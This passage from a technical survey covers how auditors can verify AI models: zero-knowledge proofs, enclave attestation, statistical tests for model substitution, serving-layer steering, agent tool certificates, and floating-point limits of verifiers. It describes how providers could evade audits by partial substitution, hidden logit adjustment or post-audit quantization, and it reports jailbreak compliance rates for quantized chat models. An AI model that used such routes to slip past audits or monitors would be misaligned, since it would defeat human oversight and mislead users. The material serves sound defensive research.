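The security of three of the six depends on how an auditor uses them: the scheme in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020); zkCNN, for the convolutional networks common in image recognition; and ezDPS, for a pipeline built around support vector machines, an older type of classifier. All three can prove accuracy on a public dataset, which a provider may know long before it commits. None of the three papers specifies a safe order of steps, but this is easy to fix because each proof system can be used in step 3 of the new protocol.

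The other three exposed schemes use data that the provider selects. Confidential-PROFITT certifies that a decision tree is fair on the provider's own training data, and it assumes the provider commits to the real data. An auditor's sample might replace that data, but the scheme also checks fairness at intermediate nodes of the tree, and nobody has proved that these checks generalize to new data. In P2NIA, the provider generates an artificial dataset and sends it to the auditor with the model's answers, but doesn't prove that the answers are genuine. The sixth scheme, Confidential-DPproof, certifies private training and is the hardest to repair.

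Of the three schemes that resist the problem, the one in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) has nearly the right order. The provider commits to its model and the client to a test set, both deposit money, and the client reveals the test set only after that. A provider that cannot prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit. FairProof avoids audit sets by issuing a separate fairness certificate to each client, so it guarantees nothing before deployment. OATH combines an initial audit with later checks on real clients' queries, and Luck and colleagues count it as resistant because of those checks. If the provider chooses the data for the initial audit, that audit is vulnerable too, so a regulator who wants a certificate before deployment should count OATH as a seventh vulnerable case.

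Even the resistant schemes formally guarantee a property only for the inputs examined. Luck and colleagues stress that none of the nine schemes is technically broken, since each proves what its designers set out to prove. The researchers chose the nine as representative examples, not at random, so six out of nine is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

### Why private training is harder

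Confidential-DPproof certifies that a provider trained its model with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the result. In its simplest form, a randomized training procedure satisfies this with parameter ε if

Pr[ Train(S₁) ∈ E ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ Train(S₂) ∈ E ]

for any two training sets S₁ and S₂ that differ in one record, and for any set *E* of possible models. The certified procedure, DP-SGD, achieves a slightly weaker version by adding random noise during training. The provider commits to its data and proves that it carried out this procedure correctly.

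Commit-sample-prove cannot fix this scheme, because the auditor has nothing to sample. The certified property concerns how the model was produced from the training data, and those data have to come from the provider. The certificate's meaning for a policyholder therefore depends on facts about the data that the proof does not check. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a policyholder has filed ten claims, each stored as one record. The factor is e^0.5, or about 1.6, for one record, but e⁵, or about 148, for all ten. The certificate is still valid, but her privacy is much weaker than ε = 0.5 suggests.

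Luck and colleagues propose that each person could sign a record with a personal key, and the provider would then prove that every record carries a valid signature from a different person. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop all other manipulations of the training data. An auditor could instead test the finished model by trying to infer whose records it was trained on, but such tests require a lot of computation and are hard to turn into a suitable *f*.

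### What a proof costs

In an accuracy audit, the provider has to prove the model's decision on every claim in *S*, so the amount of computation usually grows with *n*. These are proofs of inference, the running of a finished model. Scaramuzza and colleagues found in their survey that research on proofs for machine learning focuses on inference, while few researchers have studied proofs of training and data preparation.

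*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long it takes to prove inferences for a fairness audit. OATH reduces the number of inferences to prove from a million to 7,600. Its estimated proving time is still 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for LeNet, an image-recognition network with 62,000 parameters. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the estimates are 115 days with OATH and 17 years with a proof of every inference.

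Zhang and colleagues' own system, FairZK, avoids proofs of inference altogether. It calculates a fairness score from the weights and two kinds of facts about the population. For each input field *i*, let δᵢ be the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δᵢ the largest distance between any person's value and the average of that person's group. A logistic regression multiplies each field by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability. Its fairness score is

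¼ · | Σ wᵢδᵢ | + ½ · Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ.

The first term measures how far apart the groups are on average, and the second measures how much people differ within each group. For deeper networks, FairZK applies a similar bound layer by layer. This requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Calculating the norm of an *F* × *F* matrix inside the proof by a standard method would take on the order of *F*³ steps. The provider instead calculates the norm outside the proof and proves only that the result is correct, which takes on the order of *F*² steps.

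| Parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 808,000 | 3.5 seconds | 412 MB | 0.5 seconds |
| 25 million | 51 seconds | 648 MB | 3 seconds |
| 47 million | 343 seconds | 1,175 MB | 16 seconds |

The proofs are large because Zhang and colleagues chose a commitment scheme that makes proving fast. FairZK uses no audit set, so a provider cannot prepare for one.

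The score's main drawback is that it is too high to be a useful limit on the parity gap. A gap cannot exceed 1, but the score did for all 18 models that Zhang and colleagues compared. A logistic regression trained on US income data had a gap of 0.19 and a score of 10.3, and a network trained on German credit data had a gap of 0.09 and a score of 2,022. This is partly due to the formula. Suppose a model's only input is between 0 and 1, has a weight of 4, and has the same distribution in both groups, with an average of 0.5. The true gap is zero, but the formula's second term alone is ½ · 4 · 0.5 = 1.

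Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the score to compare models. Among models of the same type trained on the same data, those with smaller gaps always had lower scores, though each comparison involved only three models. This order does not hold across datasets. A network with a gap of 0.01 on the credit data scored 301, while one with a gap of 0.25 on the COMPAS data scored 173. A regulator could not use such scores to certify that a model meets a 5-point limit.

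The score also bounds the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, which can be much smaller than the difference in decisions. If the insurer approves every claim with a probability above 50%, and the model gives every woman 49% and every man 51%, the averages differ by 2 percentage points and the approval rates by 100.

Proofs of inference are possible for language models, but slow. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues named zkLLM, from 2024, as the most recent such system. It can prove one inference of a 13-billion-parameter model in 15 minutes on graphics processors. At that speed, proving the 10,000 inferences of an accuracy audit one after another would take 104 days, and proving OATH's 7,600 would take 79. Splitting the work across several machines would shorten this but require paying for more machines. A provider whose model is already public can avoid some of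 the work, because it needs neither a commitment nor zero knowledge.

### What every certificate assumes

Even if proofs become easier to produce, each certificate still depends on assumptions that its proof cannot check. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes such assumptions explicit for software built around language models. Its certificates, developed at the company Ascendr, are proofs in Lean 4, not zero-knowledge proofs. Lean 4 is a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a mathematical argument. The certificates cover the calculations around a language model, not the model itself. For instance, one limits how much of an answer the retrieved documents may contradict, given a judgement on each claim in the answer.

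Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on. Of Koomullil's 46 checked declarations, 17 need no axioms at all. The other 29 depend on Lean's standard axioms and on further assumptions that Koomullil declares by name. Some of these further assumptions are mathematical statements not yet proved, and some are cryptographic. Five of the assumptions will always depend on people or machine learning. They concern paraphrases, how an answer is divided into claims, whether a document supports or contradicts a claim, the confidence in each step of an argument, and whether samples are independent and come from one distribution.

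Koomullil therefore separates computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct. The certificates are meant to provide only the first. The insurer's certificate has the same limitation, and one can sort its assumptions similarly.

Some of the assumptions behind a certificate are cryptographic. The commitment must be binding and the proof system must be sound. Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers and must then delete those numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend systems with a "transparent" setup, which involves no such secrets, and systems that would withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers can study these assumptions without knowing anything about insurance. The other assumptions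 concern the choice of property, the distribution and the labels.

A certificate's usefulness depends on which property it certifies. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women file insurance claims, and 700 claims in each group are valid. The model approves exactly the 700 valid claims from men. It also approves 700 claims from women, but only 500 of these are valid. The insurer could prove that the demographic parity gap, the difference in overall approval rates, is zero, even though the model approves all valid claims from men and only 71% of those from women. A certificate for "equal opportunity", the difference in approval rates among valid claims, would reveal this disparity.

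In one of Koomullil's experiments, the chosen property was too narrow. A Lean-checked filter for an AI agent's actions blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The filter missed the rest because its formal conditions did not cover them, although the proofs about those conditions were valid.

The guarantee of t + 2δ also requires that the auditor drew the claims independently from the relevant population. A policyholder who receives com, *S* and the proof can check that f(h, S) = 1, but not whether the auditor chose *S* at random. She also cannot tell whether the insurer committed before it saw *S*, because the proof does not record the order of events. She has to trust the auditor on both points, unless a public timestamp shows when the insurer committed and public random numbers determine the sample.

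The labels are the decisions that the auditor counts as correct. If experts mislabel 3% of claims, a model with a certified error of at most 9% could have a true error of up to 12%. Systematic labeling mistakes are worse than random ones. For example, an auditor might save money by taking the labels from the insurer's past decisions. If the insurer used to deny valid claims for water damage, it could then prove that a model that still denies them is accurate according to those labels.

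## How can a user check that the certified model is the one being served?

A certificate for the insurer's model helps a policyholder only if the insurer uses that model to decide her claim. She sees the decision but not the program that produced it.

The model names that unofficial resellers advertise are often unreliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to commercial language models in regions where the makers do not offer it, and found 187 research papers that had used them. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each answer requests for one named model) from three of these services. Eleven failed a test that compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Most of the sellers are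 anonymous individuals, so these results are weak evidence about established providers.

A user can link an answer to the audited model by a proof, by attestation or by a statistical test:

| | Proof of inference | Attestation | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user checks | A proof that the committed model gives this answer | A signed report on the code and model that gave this answer | Whether the answers resemble those of a reference |
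| What the user trusts | The cryptography | The maker of the hardware | The reference, and that test questions pass for ordinary ones |
| Must the provider cooperate? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the result concerns | A single answer | A single answer | The tested requests as a group |

### A proof for every answer

The insurer can attach to each decision a zero-knowledge proof that the decision came from the model behind the signed commitment com. The policyholder's software checks the proof and compares com with the value in the audit report, so she does not have to trust the insurer's staff or computers.

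The main obstacle is how long a proof takes to produce. zkLLM takes 15 minutes per answer, which would be acceptable for an insurance claim but not for a chat. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives about two minutes per interaction for another system, which is still too slow for conversation.

Random checks reduce the work. The insurer first commits to all its answers, and a random draw then decides which ones it has to prove. By the rule of three, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching a substitute that gave 1% of the answers. At 15 minutes per proof, this takes 75 hours of computation, however many answers the insurer gave. But someone has to collect the answers of many users, and a policyholder whose answer isn't drawn gets no proof of her own.

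A proof covers only the calculation written into its circuit. If the insurer applies the approval threshold outside the circuit, it can raise the threshold without invalidating any proof. Language models use random numbers to choose their words. Unless the protocol fixes these numbers independently of the provider, the provider could generate several answers, all with valid proofs, and send the one it prefers.

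### A signed report from the hardware

Attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from a chip. It uses an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's operator should be unable to read or change it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes hashes of the firmware and the loaded program. It signs these hashes, called the measurement, with a key that never leaves the chip, and anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key.

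Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that uses enclaves both for the audit and for serving the model afterwards. In the insurer's case it works like this:

1. An enclave starts from a published program, generates a key pair, and issues an attestation with its measurement and public key.
2. The insurer and the auditor compare the measurement with that of the published program. The insurer then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the audit program and the audit set. Neither sees the other's data.
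3. The enclave runs the audit and obtains a result R, such as an error rate. It signs an attestation that links R to the hashes of the model, the audit program and the audit set. This record goes into a public log.
4. Later, an enclave that serves the model fetches the record, hashes the model that the insurer loads, and stops if the hashes differ.
5. The user sends an encrypted request. With the answer, the enclave returns an attestation that links the request, the answer, the model's hash and R.

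The user's software then makes four checks. The signature must be valid under the hardware maker's key. The measurement must match the published program, which anyone can rebuild from its source code. The model's hash must appear in the log next to the audit the user relies on. The request in the attestation must match the one she made. If the insurer submits the claim on her behalf, this last check shows whether the insurer changed any details.

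Unlike commit-sample-prove, this protocol keeps the audit set secret from the insurer, so the auditor can reuse the same claims. The insurer still learns R each time, so the auditor needs the wider margins for repeated use of an audit set.

The user's check is only as reliable as the log, which serves as an audit registry. Everyone has to see the same entries, or a provider could show policyholders a record that no regulator has seen. Zhou points to Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website certificates, as a precedent. The registry also has to include failed attempts, because an insurer that submits enough inadequate models will probably get one through by chance. The audit set stays secret, so the user sees only its hash and must trust the auditor to have chosen good claims.

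Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of a conventional processor without an enclave, $2.61. The enclave only about doubles that cost, and most of the remaining increase comes from not using a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a total cost factor of about five on graphics processors with built-in protection.

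The user has to trust the maker of the hardware. In the prototype this is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. An auditor could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers so that each user can choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the audit set. Researchers published attacks on such hardware in 2021, 2024 and 2025, so an attestation is reliable only while the maker has repaired every known flaw in the chip and its firmware.

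Schnabl and colleagues also had to quantize the model (round its weights to fewer digits) because memory was limited. Their protocol allows a provider to audit the quantized model and serve the original. The log then shows that one derives from the other, but not that they behave alike. In the experiments, the quantized model answered 51.4% of questions in a knowledge test correctly and the original answered 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

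### Comparing answers with a reference

A user can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, even without the provider's cooperation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. Let P be the distribution of the trusted copy's answers to a set of prompts and Q that of the service's answers. The null hypothesis is P = Q.

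The test measures the similarity k(y, y′) of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then estimates

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)],

where *p* and *p′* are independent answers from P, and *q* and *q′* are independent answers from Q. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and it grows as answers from the same source become more alike than answers from different sources. Suppose all answers consist of one word, and the reference says "yes" 70% of the time and the service 60%. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.58, two answers from the service with 0.52, and one of each with 0.54. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 · 0.54 = 0.02. To find out how large a value chance alone produces, the auditor draws both samples from the reference many times, or repeatedly shuffles the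 two sets of answers.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much less likely to detect weights stored with 16 bits instead of 32. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

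Cai, Shi and colleagues had less success with quantized models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), they found that on smaller models the equality test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually only about as often as it would raise a false alarm. Classifiers they trained to tell the original model's text from the quantized model's did no better than guessing.

The knowledge-boundary fingerprint, first published in May 2026 by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *KBF*, uses facts that a model only just knows. All models know common facts, and no model answers very obscure questions consistently. In between are questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while others answer differently. The auditor asks the reference model for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions that it answers consistently under varied settings.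 The auditor then asks the reference these questions once more and calculates an upper limit p₀ on how often it contradicts itself, with 99% confidence. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the service. If *k* of *n* valid answers deviate from the stored ones, the service fails when

Pr[ X ≥ k ] < 5%, where X is binomial with parameters n and p₀.

For GPT-5.4, Fang and colleagues kept 317 questions, and the model contradicted itself on about 5 of them (1.6%). This gives a p₀ of about 4.1%, so a service fails if it deviates on 20 or more questions.

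In comparisons among 16 endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but such a small sample is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 17%. Another 28 comparisons in September 2026 also produced no false alarm, which lowers the limit to about 7%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the models added in September, cost $0.67.

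A field study tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, and seven failed. Six of the seven claimed to serve Claude models, and two of those were close to the threshold. At a false alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain one or two failures in 28 tests, but not the deviation rates of 44% and 48% at two of the endpoints.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use even simpler questions, which ask a model to pick a number, letter or colour from a short list. This works because models differ in which options they pick most often. A test with five such questions and 250 requests in total cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. Across 240 pairs of models, they report high detection rates when the service replaces the advertised model completely.

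### When only some requests go to another model

A service may send only a share π of its requests to a cheaper model, for instance when the advertised one is overloaded. Its answers then follow the mixture (1 − π)P + πQ, where P is the advertised model's output distribution and Q is now the substitute's. If π is 1%, the probability that 300 random probes all miss the substitute is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

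That calculation assumes that a single answer from the substitute reveals it, as a failed proof or a missing attestation would. In a statistical test, the answer has to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose the genuine model deviates from its stored answers on 2% of questions and the substitute on 40%. With π = 1%, the overall rate rises from 2% to only 2.38%. To detect this rise with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor needs about 16,000 questions instead of 300. With π = 10%, the rate rises to 5.8% and about 260 questions are enough. The equality test has the same difficulty because its MMD shrinks with π², so if 10% of requests go to the substitute, the MMD is a hundredth of its value for complete replacement.

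Fang and colleagues simulated partial substitution with stored answers from eight pairs of models. Even with two rounds of questions, their test reached a 95% detection rate only when a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, or when a substitute in the same class as the original handled 22% to 55%. A service that diverted 1% of its requests to a substitute would almost always pass the test.

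The auditor's questions, like canaries, work only if the service can't recognize them. Fang and colleagues therefore generate new questions for each reference model and can rephrase them as ordinary requests.

Even a reliable estimate of π has limited value for an individual user. A policyholder who learns that at most 5% of decisions came from another model still doesn't know whether hers was one of them.

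### Harmless differences

An honest service may also give different answers from the reference. Most language models choose their words partly at random. Rounding can vary with the hardware and with the other requests the computer is processing. An operator may add a system prompt that tells the model to act as a customer adviser. Honest services will fail the check unless the auditor tolerates such differences, but tolerating them makes small substitutions harder to detect.

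Fang and colleagues measured this effect with five models under six configurations, five of which added a role prompt. In 30 comparisons of a model with itself, the equality test raised 29 false alarms, three other methods raised between 6 and 23, and the knowledge-boundary test raised none. Miao and colleagues also found that a change of settings alone can make a service fail their test, and that a failed test cannot show the cause.

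Whether the 29 rejections were false alarms depends on what the auditor wants to know. The equality test checks whether the answers have the same distribution, and a role prompt does change that distribution. The knowledge-boundary test does not flag such changes, so it would probably also pass a service whose system prompt told the model to discourage policyholders from filing claims.

An auditor can also check an answer by replaying the request, which means running the recorded input through the declared model again and comparing the two outputs. If 50 random replays all match, the auditor can be 99% confident that at most 8.8% of answers would fail to match. But this is useful only if the declared model gives the same output each time and other models answer differently. Zhou compared outputs from nine models at seven providers. The average share of matching characters between two runs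 of the same model ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Between models from different providers it was 11.4%, so a replay can hardly distinguish Kimi K2.5 from another model.

Zhou proposes counting two prose answers as a match if at least 10% of their characters agree, and writes that the average agreement between providers is well below this threshold. The average is actually slightly above the threshold, so an average pair of answers from different providers would pass. Zhou also combines four measures of similarity, which should separate models better than character agreement alone.

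### What counts as the same model

A user could confirm that a service runs the audited weights and still get different behaviour. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a formal account of how this can happen. A language model assigns a probability P(w | x) to each possible next token *w* after a text *x*. Before one is drawn, the serving software can adjust these probabilities:

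P′(w | x) ∝ P(w | x) · exp(λ·s(w)).

Here *s* is a score that is higher for tokens the operator favours, and λ is the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the insurer's chat assistant recommends repair firms A and B with equal probability. If the operator sets λ·s to ln 3, or about 1.1, for A and to 0 for B, the assistant recommends A 75% of the time. The weights and their hash do not change, and the prompt contains no instruction to favour A.

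Camargo shows that such adjustments can produce any distribution Q, provided that Q gives no probability to tokens that P rules out. To prove this, Camargo sets λ·s(w) = ln( Q(w | x) / P(w | x) ), which turns P into Q. But a different model could produce Q without any adjustment. The two systems would give the same answers with the same probabilities, so an auditor can detect a preference by querying but cannot tell, with any number of queries, whether it comes from the weights or from the serving software.

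The weights are therefore too narrow a definition of "the same model", which has to cover the whole serving pipeline, from the system prompt and filters to the sampling settings and routing rules. Camargo proposes an attestation of the form

R = Sign( H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t ),

which contains hashes of the weights θ, of the rules I for adjusting probabilities, of the sampling settings S and of the serving code C, together with the time *t*. A separate list, intended as a standard description of a deployed system, adds the system prompt, the retrieval sources and any changes to activations, but leaves out the code and the time. A user would need both sets of items.

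Some of these items are hard to certify with a hash. If the assistant retrieves documents from a collection that the insurer updates daily, a certificate that covers the collection expires every day, but leaving the collection out means that updates could change the assistant's behaviour unchecked. The adjustment can also depend on what the operator knows about the user. The same rules, with the same hash, may treat an auditor's new account differently from that of a customer of ten years, so the auditor has to test them with varied profiles.

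Camargo makes a conceptual argument and does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its models in this way. An attestation would show only that the declared rules were in force, and whether those rules are fair is a question for the auditor or the law.

### Binding a certificate to an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as those for searching files or making payments. Agents can gain new tools while they run. An enclave's measurement may not reveal this, because it covers the program loaded at the start, and a list of tools may arrive later as data. The insurer's agent might pass its audit with read-only access to policies and later gain a tool that cancels them, without any change to its weights or program.

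Zhou proposes certificates that cover an agent's tools. A list records each tool's name, version, code hash, and permissions, and the certificate contains a hash of the whole list. Whenever the agent requests access to a protected resource, a verifier hashes the agent's current list and refuses access if the result differs from the one in the certificate. After any change to the list, a person or organization has to authorize the agent again. New conversations and memories do not affect the hash, since they influence which actions the agent chooses but not which ones are available to it.

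The basic check takes about 0.1 milliseconds but requires the agent to disclose its full list of tools, which a company may want to hide from business partners. A variant that takes about 14 milliseconds lets the agent prove that its certificate is valid and meets certain conditions without revealing the rest.

The comparison assumes that the verifier receives the agent's true list of tools. For tools whose source code is secret, the hash covers only a public description, which gives the tool's name, version and request format. A tool's operator could change what it does without changing this description, and the certificate would remain valid.

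Verification is also harder when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the insurer's agent relies on a damage estimate from an outside agent whose answers no one can verify. A replay of the insurer's agent can show that it processed the estimate correctly, but not that the estimate came from the stated model. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in a chain prevents verification of everything after it, and suggests a human check, attestation or a second independent run at that point.

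## Does a proof about a network hold for the program that runs it?

Attestation can show a policyholder that the audited weights and code produced her answer. If the audit report contains a proof about the model, she still needs to know whether the proof applies to that code. Most such proofs describe the model as a function on real numbers, which the insurer's computers only approximate.

### What a verifier proves

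Formal verification means proving that a network has a stated property on every input in some region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The most studied property is robustness. Let f_j(x) be the score that the network gives to decision *j* for an input *x*, and let *k* be the decision with the highest score for a particular claim x*. The network is robust around x* with tolerance ε if

f_k(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ k and every x with |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε in all fields i.

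For the insurer, this could mean that no small change to the numbers in an approved claim leads to a denial.

A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the statement holds, without exception, whenever it returns "true". The problem is hard in the worst case, but verifiers can often solve it for small networks by calculating bounds layer by layer. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier then uses this interval as an input to the next layer. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score of decision *k* is above the highest possible score of every other decision.

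### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, so it has no exact representation of 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. As a result,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1.

With real numbers, both results would be 1. A network adds up thousands of products in each layer, and parallel hardware splits these sums among many processing units. The order in which the hardware combines the partial sums may change from run to run, or with the number of requests it processes together. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied outputs scores higher.

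In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early warning that rounding differences can invalidate a proof. They trained networks to recognize digits and small photographs, then ran them with five implementations of the same operation from the PyTorch software library. For each implementation, they found an image that the program classified differently from a nearly identical one, although the verifier MIPVerify had certified that this could not happen. They chose images very close to the boundary between two classes, so the result does not show how often rounding affects ordinary inputs.

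Rounding errors in MIPVerify's own calculations were part of the problem. A more careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its intervals always contain the exact result. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that even this does not guarantee anything about the running program.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

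Szász and colleagues define the deployment environment ℰ as everything that affects the numerical result: the number format, the hardware, software optimizations, the order of operations and any randomness in that order. For a network with weights θ, r(x; θ, ℰ) is the set of outputs that the program produces for *x* with nonzero probability. A verifier is theoretically sound if its answer "true" guarantees the robustness statement for *f*. It is practically sound if "true" guarantees that, for every computer-representable *x* in the region, no other decision overtakes *k* in any output in r(x; θ, ℰ).

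The sum above shows how a verifier can be theoretically sound but not practically sound. If the verifier calculates 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶), every step is exact and its interval is [1, 1]. This interval contains the exact result, but a program that calculates (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ outputs 0. If the verifier had used the program's order and rounded outward, its interval would have been [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1.

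Szász and colleagues proved that interval methods are practically sound if the program always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order. If the program may use any order, a verifier that uses an unsuitable one will miss a possible output for some sums. Adding the numbers in order of size does not solve the problem. Szász and colleagues also suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

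To test existing verifiers, researchers altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the deployment environment. On a graphics processor, one altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but 0.11% when it processed one at a time. The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A configuration passed if it did not declare any altered network robust on any of 100 images.

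| What the network's behaviour depends on | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy case | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, intermediate case | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hard case | 10 of 10 |

DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed the intermediate case, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since no theorem guarantees it. The failures in the hard case are weaker evidence than those involving the number format, because the hard network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. Floating-point arithmetic allows the altered behaviour, but it did not occur in these runs.

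Szász and colleagues designed these networks to mislead verifiers, so the failure counts do not show how often a proof fails for a normally trained network. But an auditor who receives a network from a provider with something to hide cannot assume it was trained normally.

The insurer could solve the problem by keeping the software, hardware and order of operations unchanged and using a verifier that follows the same steps. It could also use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't affect the result as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Zero-knowledge proofs already work with whole numbers, but such a proof applies to the whole-number version of the network, so the insurer must run that version when serving customers.

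### How large a margin is enough

A proof about the theoretical model can still cover the running one if it establishes a sufficient margin. Suppose the program changes each score by at most η:

|r_j(x) − f_j(x)| ≤ η for every decision j and every x in the region,

where r_j(x) is any score that the program can produce. In the worst case, the winner's score falls by η and a competitor's rises by η, so

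r_k(x) − r_j(x) ≥ (f_k(x) − η) − (f_j(x) + η) = f_k(x) − f_j(x) − 2η.

The right side is positive if the winning margin exceeds 2η. The verifier therefore has to prove f_k(x) − f_j(x) > 2η over the whole region, not just f_k(x) > f_j(x). For example, scores of 2.3 and 2.1 keep their order if η is 0.05, but if η is 0.1, both could end up at 2.2. If the insurer compares a single score with a fixed threshold, the score only has to be more than η away from the threshold.

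The difficulty is finding η. For a sum of *n* products, numerical analysts have a bound that holds for any order of additions. The error is at most about

n · u · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|,

where *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 · 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the bound is 0.0006. In the example with 10¹⁶, the absolute values add up to 2 · 10¹⁶, so the bound allows an error of several units even in double precision. Later layers can also amplify the errors of earlier ones, and in a deep network the worst-case η may exceed every margin. An auditor who measures the change on test inputs will get a smaller number, but it is only an estimate and not a bound for every input.

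A language model needs a large enough margin at every token, because a changed token becomes part of the input for the next one. If rounding had an independent 0.1% chance of changing each token, about 39% of 500-token answers would differ somewhere.

### Compressing a model after the audit

The insurer may quantize its model after the audit to save memory. The margin condition still applies, but η is much larger. With 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding can change a weight by up to 0.067. A worst-case bound for a whole language model would rarely be small enough to be useful, so researchers instead measure how compression changes behaviour.

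Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's refusals, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

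In another test, which started each reply with a few compliant words, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya, who labeled replies without knowing which version had written them, found an increase of 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

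A changed answer to a single prompt is weak evidence that compression affected safety. Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which predicted ordinary replies almost exactly as well as the originals. But only 7% to 35% of the copies' replies matched the originals' token for token, and the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall rates of harmful replies did not differ significantly.

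Kaya then tested whether other weight changes as large as the 4-bit rounding error would have the same effect. Random changes of that size had almost no effect on average, while reversing the sign of the rounding error reversed the estimated change in behaviour. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between compression methods. A different 4-bit format, from the program llama.cpp, did not change the behaviour of either Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B.

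A provider can also compress a model's cache, which stores a "key" and a "value" vector for every earlier token in each layer as the model generates text. The model's attention mechanism compares the current token with the keys to determine how much each value contributes. For long texts, the cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. Compressing it doesn't change the weights or their hash, so an auditor who checks only the hash won't detect the compression.

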